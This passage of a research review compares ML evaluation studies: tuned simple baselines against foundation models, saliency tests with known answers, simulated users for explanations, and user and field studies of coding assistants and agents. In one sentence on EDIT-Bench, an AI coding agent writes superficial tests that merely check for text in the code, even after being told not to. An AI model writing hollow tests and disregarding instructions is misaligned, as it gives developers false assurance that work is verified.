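| Genomics | 18 | DASHA | 0.761 | 0.725 (Caduceus-PH) |
| Satellite images | 9 | DASHA | 77.85 | 78.80 (DOFA-Large) |
| Time series | 28 | Auto-AR | 0.551 (error) | 0.538 (TTM) |

DASHA led on average in genomics, but it beat every foundation model on only seven of the 18 tasks, all of them about chemical marks on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. At least one foundation model scored higher on each of the other 11. On satellite images, DASHA lost to the foundation models by about one point. An untuned network of the same type scored only 73.97, so comparing the foundation models with that network would have greatly overstated their advantage.

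In time series, TTM's error was about 2% lower than Auto-AR's, and its average rank across the tasks was clearly better (2.21 against 5.45). Xu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they say that Auto-AR matches or outperforms every open model. But Auto-AR has at most 513 coefficients, while TTM has 5 million and had to learn from a large collection of other series. Most of Auto-AR's benefit came from its longer memory, since even untuned autoregression had an error of 0.556, compared with 0.896 for Auto-ARIMA, the standard automatic method.

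Simple models stayed competitive when Xu and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, even though foundation models would be expected to help most when labelled data are scarce. Two foundation models did beat the simple models in genomics, and one did in each of the other fields. The study covers only classification and forecasting. Biologists also use genomics models to explore sequences, and a prediction benchmark cannot measure how useful they are for that.

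### Datadog's reply in time series

One exception in the 2024 study was Toto, a forecasting model from Datadog, Talwalkar's other employer. It was closed at the time, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison and used its published scores on six datasets. Toto's average error was lower than Auto-AR's (0.505 against 0.534), mainly because of the ETTh2 dataset.

A year later Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *This Time is Different*. (This is Ben Cohen of Datadog, not Talwalkar's student Jeremy Cohen.) Talwalkar and Zongzhe Xu, joint first author of the critical study, also co-authored this paper. The new Toto is a transformer with 151 million parameters that forecasts "zero-shot", using only the recent history of a series it has never trained on. It was trained on about 2.4 trillion data points, and some 43% of the training mixture consists of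 measurements from Datadog's own computer systems, such as processor load and error counts. The paper also introduces BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 series of that kind.

On BOOM, Toto's error was 0.617 times that of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. The next best foundation model scored 0.710 and Auto-ARIMA 0.824. These baselines are not comparable with those of the 2024 study. Cohen and colleagues ran Auto-ARIMA and two other classical methods with nearly default settings, a practice that Xu and colleagues had shown to be misleading, and did not include Auto-AR. They also left out neural networks trained on each series, arguing that a company monitoring millions or billions of series cannot train a model for every one. This is a fair objection to large networks, but it applies less to a zero-shot form of Auto-AR, which fits a short autoregression to the same history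 that a foundation model receives. Xu and colleagues had proposed this form as the default baseline for zero-shot models and found it competitive with open zero-shot models at short horizons.

The paper's other tests are more informative. On GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, Toto scored 0.673, against 0.762 for PatchTST, a neural network trained on the target data. The two papers also share some older datasets, including four about electricity transformers. Averaging Auto-AR's published errors over the four forecast horizons allows a direct comparison with zero-shot Toto:

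| Dataset | Squared error, Auto-AR | Squared error, Toto | Absolute error, Auto-AR | Absolute error, Toto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.395 | 0.435 | 0.417 | 0.413 |
| ETTh2 | 0.339 | 0.340 | 0.387 | 0.363 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.378 |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Auto-AR does better on squared error, which punishes large misses, while Toto does better on absolute error for three of the four datasets. Auto-AR had the advantage of being trained on each dataset. When Cohen and colleagues trained Toto on them too, its squared error fell to 0.349 on ETTm1 and 0.244 on ETTm2, slightly better than Auto-AR's, and stayed level with Auto-AR's on ETTh2. The closed model's remarkably low average squared error on ETTh2, about 0.17, did not recur.

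Cohen and colleagues suggest that good simple models already score close to the best possible on these older datasets. If so, a harder benchmark such as BOOM is the right place to look for the benefits of pretraining, and Toto leads other foundation models there by a wide margin. No one has yet run a well-tuned autoregression on BOOM, so it is unknown whether Toto would have a similar lead over one.

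### What the master's students did next

Jeffrey Li applied controlled comparison to training data. In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), participants keep the model and training procedure fixed and compete to choose the best text from a common pool of web pages, so any difference in the final scores comes from the data. Li's next benchmark, TiC-LM (2025), tests ways of updating a language model without retraining it from scratch.

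One of the scaling chapters in Roberts's 2026 dissertation covers test-time scaling, in which a model uses extra computation when it answers, for instance by attempting a problem several times. Each attempt takes less computation with a small model. Roberts argues that anyone planning to use a model this way should train a smaller one on much more data than is optimal under the usual scaling formulas. Another chapter examines whether the best balance between model size and data is different for recalling facts than for reasoning.

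In the AutoML Decathlon competition, entrants built automated methods during a development phase, then faced a separate test phase on diverse, unfamiliar tasks, with limits on computing. Comparing entries requires combining results measured in different units, and a plain average can mislead when one task dominates, as ETTh2 did for the first Toto. Roberts uses performance profiles, which record, for each factor τ, the share of tasks on which a method comes within τ times the best result. A method within 10% of the best on six tasks out of ten has a profile value of 0.6 at τ = 1.1. The area under this curve, the AUP score, is higher for methods that are rarely far behind the best, and it limits the effect of any one extreme result. Roberts has since applied the same score to AI agents that carry out research tasks.

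## Simulated tests, user studies and field data on explanations and coding assistants

An explanation of a model usually has no known answer to check it against. Developers of explanation methods therefore tended to optimize technical measures, such as the fidelity in Jeffrey Li's theorems, while promising broader benefits like trust in models or easier debugging. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues argued for judging each method by a narrow, stated use case. They compared explanations to medical tests. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone, but it doesn't give a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health.

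Chen and colleagues' main example is a model that finds tennis rackets in photographs. "Debug the model" is too vague a task to test, so the example uses a narrower one, finding out whether the model uses the player as a cue for the racket. Researchers can train some models that do this and some that don't, then see whether an explanation helps people tell them apart. Chen and colleagues also suggested simulating the task before recruiting anyone, because when people fail, it is hard to know whether the explanation lacked the necessary information or they misread it. The racket example was hypothetical, but the group later ran tests of this sort.

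### Images with a known explanation

The usual test of a saliency method compares the pixels it highlights with the object a person would expect the model to use. But a model may recognize a baseball bat from the batter and the glove, and the test would then reject a heat map that correctly highlighted them.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) avoided this problem by using images whose correct explanation was known. Each image is a black square, 64 pixels wide, that may contain a white letter, a large box and a small box in random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations. Under one labelling rule, an image is positive if it contains both boxes and negative otherwise, regardless of the letter. The researchers train a network on all the combinations and test it on new images of each.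 They compare images that differ in a single object to confirm which objects change the network's answer. If only the boxes do, a correct heat map for a positive image must mark the boxes and not the letter.

The study tested ten leading saliency methods on seven rules. Two rules depended on a single object, and the other five combined several. One of the five, for example, used the letter unless the large box was present, in which case it used whether the small box was also present. A heat map succeeded if more than half of its weight fell on the relevant objects. Most methods met this standard on average for the single-object rules, though they got worse as more objects appeared in the image. On the five complex rules, only one method succeeded for every combination of objects tested, and it did so on only one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every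 object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network was following.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already found that some saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of those conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks used. Tests with letters and boxes could have this problem too, but Kim and colleagues saw the same drop on complex rules with three network designs, and again with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, where every method did worse. Passing the 2018 checks also did not guarantee accuracy, since the plain gradient method had passed them but was among the weakest in Kim and colleagues' tests.

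### An algorithm in place of the user

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanation methods, often the best known. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed first screening the methods with an algorithm that stands in for the user.

In one of their use cases, a model predicts the price of a piece of furniture from its height and length, and the user has to say whether making it longer would raise the predicted price. The researchers generate many such questions from many different pricing models, which they also use to compute the right answers. Each question contains what a person would see: the measurements, the predicted price and, if there is an explanation, an importance score for each measurement. The researchers then train a separate model, the "agent", to predict the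 answers, much as a participant would learn from practice questions with feedback. Because the questions come from many pricing models, the agent cannot simply memorize one. Finally, they score the agent on new questions. If it does much better with one explanation method than with another, the first method supplies more of the information the task requires.

In a second use case, the user predicts the model's output; the human results for this one come from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In a third, the user judges whether an income model learned from faulty data, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. For each of the first and third use cases, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions.

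| Use case | Information given | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of a longer item | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
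| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME fits a simple model around one input, so its scores give a good idea of how a small change in length affects the price. SHAP divides a prediction among the features. A positive SHAP score for length means that the item's length contributed to a high price, but more length wouldn't necessarily raise it further. This probably explains why LIME was so much better for the furniture question. For the faulty ages, SHAP and a GAM (a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature) both did far better than LIME. No method was best for everything, which is consistent with the argument for use cases.

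Large differences between methods in the agent's scores also appeared in people's scores, but small ones did not. On the furniture question, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with a GAM, and worst with no explanation. People's scores were in the reverse order, though none of those differences was statistically significant. For predicting outputs, the agent's and people's scores were in the same order, but the human scores had overlapping margins of error of seven to nine points.

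The agent's accuracy also doesn't predict human accuracy. With LIME, some workers learned how to use the scores and others never did. In pilot studies, people struggled once an item had three or more features, and a fuller definition of "importance score" led many of them to adopt a wrong strategy. Tests with simulated users don't show these problems. A simulated user could also do well with explanations that misdescribe the model in a predictable way. Where people learn better than machines, simulated tests might rule out an explanation that people would find useful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend simulated users only for choosing what to test on people, and three use cases are enough to support that limited role.

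### Finding the groups where a model fails

A model with high average accuracy may still do badly on a group of inputs, such as stop signs in snow. Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups by clustering images according to their content and the model's errors. A person then has to describe what the images in each cluster, or "slice", have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) checked whether these descriptions were true. Researchers had often treated a slice as useful if someone could describe it.

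Their 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices of up to 20 photographs. Four slices came from an algorithm called Domino, four came from Plumb's PlaneSpot, and four were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each slice, the participant described a group on which the model seemed to fail and marked the photographs that fitted the description. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's accuracy on that type of object in general.

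Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. Participants were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with the random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Plumb, a co-author, thus helped publish a result that was unfavorable to his own method, PlaneSpot.

Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random mistakes, but ease of description was a poor guide to whether they were right. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an algorithm rewarded for finding errors may pick out the few mistakes in a group that the model mostly handles well. The three people who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter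 of the slices. The study is small and covers one model, and excluding descriptions with few matching photographs may have removed some rare groups. Still, the practical advice to test a description on new images before acting on it is sound.

### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

By 2024 Chen had moved from explanations to programming assistants, which had a similar gap between technical scores and usefulness. Developers ranked language models on benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short interview-style problems that a model solves alone. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive.

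The analysis covered 243 people, 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding problems as possible, and a problem counted as solved once the code passed hidden tests. A control group of 39 worked without AI. The others each used a single model, through either autocomplete, which suggests code as the user types, or a chat window.

The control group took about 400 seconds per task. Participants with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, those with the larger CodeLlama model were 64 seconds faster, and those with GPT-4o were 60 seconds faster, while those with the smaller CodeLlama were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the control group.

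Among the chat models, the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller one, and people finished tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so it is plausible but far from certain that gains in speed level off as benchmark scores rise. People were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, though the researchers added the GPT-4o group later and did not randomize it with the others. Assistance seemed to save the most time on reshaping data (26.3%), but people took 11.4% longer with it on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself.

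Programmers' preferences were a poor guide to how fast they worked. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller model, and rated the larger one less helpful, even though they worked faster with it. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive. How often accepted code was still there a minute later matched the productivity results better. But all the tasks were short, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that results might differ for projects lasting weeks.

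### Votes from working programmers

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected field data in *Copilot Arena*, which meant giving up that control over tasks. They built a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing tab accepts the top one and shift+tab the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The user can also ignore both and keep typing. The extension randomizes the order of the completions, and it shows neither until both are ready so that the faster model has no advantage within a pair.

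To turn the votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues gave each model i a strength β_i and assumed that the probability of model i beating model j is

p_ij = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j)).

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.4 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to about 60%. The researchers estimated the strengths from all the votes together, then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the votes to see which differences were reliable.

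In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. In the ranking published in February 2025, DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the top tier, with Codestral just behind. Qwen 2.5 Coder was near the bottom, although it did much better on standard benchmarks. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard coding benchmarks. These correlations are rough because each compares at most ten models.

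The tasks may account for much of the difference. Algorithm design is common in benchmarks but made up only 18% of people's work with the extension, and models' relative performance varied much more across task types than across programming languages. In the February preprint, Chi and colleagues attributed the differences in ranking to "more realistic" data. In the version published that July, they described the data only as "unique", which is easier to defend.

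People may prefer code that is wrong. Chi and colleagues respond that tests are all-or-nothing, whereas a vote can give credit to a completion that is slightly wrong but still useful. They add that the median voter took seven seconds, so people were not accepting everything immediately. Seven seconds is enough to read a few lines but hardly enough to check them, and RealHumanEval had already shown that acceptance and productivity do not always move together. Chi and colleagues call the ranking informative but not a sole measure of quality.

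The users also selected themselves. Chi and colleagues advertised in open-source communities and offered free access to models instead of payment, which may attract enthusiasts and put off people whose employers restrict such tools. The users' work did span 103 programming languages and 24 natural languages, but Chi and colleagues accept that the sample may not represent all programmers. Users also cast only about one vote for every 390 suggestions, so the ranking reflects the moments when someone liked a completion enough to keep it.

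### From votes to tests and ratings

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of correctness to field data. The researchers collected real requests to change existing code, in which the user highlights a passage and types an instruction. These instructions are often terse, such as "do not use R style, use python style", and make sense only alongside the code.

The researchers discarded most of these requests when building test problems. They started with 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users, kept those in Python and JavaScript, and dropped trivial and near-duplicate requests. This left 109 problems for which programmers could write reliable tests. Translation into other natural languages raised the total to 540, but these are versions of the same 109 problems, so the benchmark covers a narrower range of tasks than 540 separate problems would. An AI coding agent could set up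 the software for the tests but was poor at writing them, often just checking for particular text in the code even after being told not to.

In November 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 led the 40 models tested, passing 64.8% of the problems, and no other model exceeded 60% in the main comparison. Models did best on fixing bugs, at 52.2% on average, and worst on adding features, at 39.6%. Scores correlated weakly with those on Aider Polyglot, an editing benchmark based on programming exercises (0.24), and with the coding section of Chatbot Arena (0.11). The weak correlation with Polyglot suggests that field data can change a ranking even when tests rather than votes decide the score.

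By then Chen was also studying agents, which carry out longer tasks by running commands and editing files. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, compared versions of the OpenHands agent across 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Users could give the agent up to five stars each time it stopped work, but only about 5% of sessions received a rating. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had submitted its code. For each version they estimated average satisfaction as

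average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where λ depends on how closely predictions track ratings. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the predictions average 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ = 1 the estimate is 3.9. If every prediction were half a star too high, the error would cancel and the estimate would still be 3.9.

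This method narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average compared with ratings alone. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. This is only roughly true, because users sent noticeably more messages in rated sessions, although the other features differed little.

Switching to a stronger language model changed satisfaction by 6 to 8%, while changes to the agent's planning or memory made less than 3% difference. In the October 2025 results, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven types of task. Chen and colleagues call this an "anti-correlation", which is a strong term for a four-to-three split. Claude Sonnet 4 also beat GPT-5 on EDIT-Bench, which uses tests instead of ratings. The benchmark results may therefore have differed from users' preferences partly because the tasks were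 different, and not only because users value something other than correct code.
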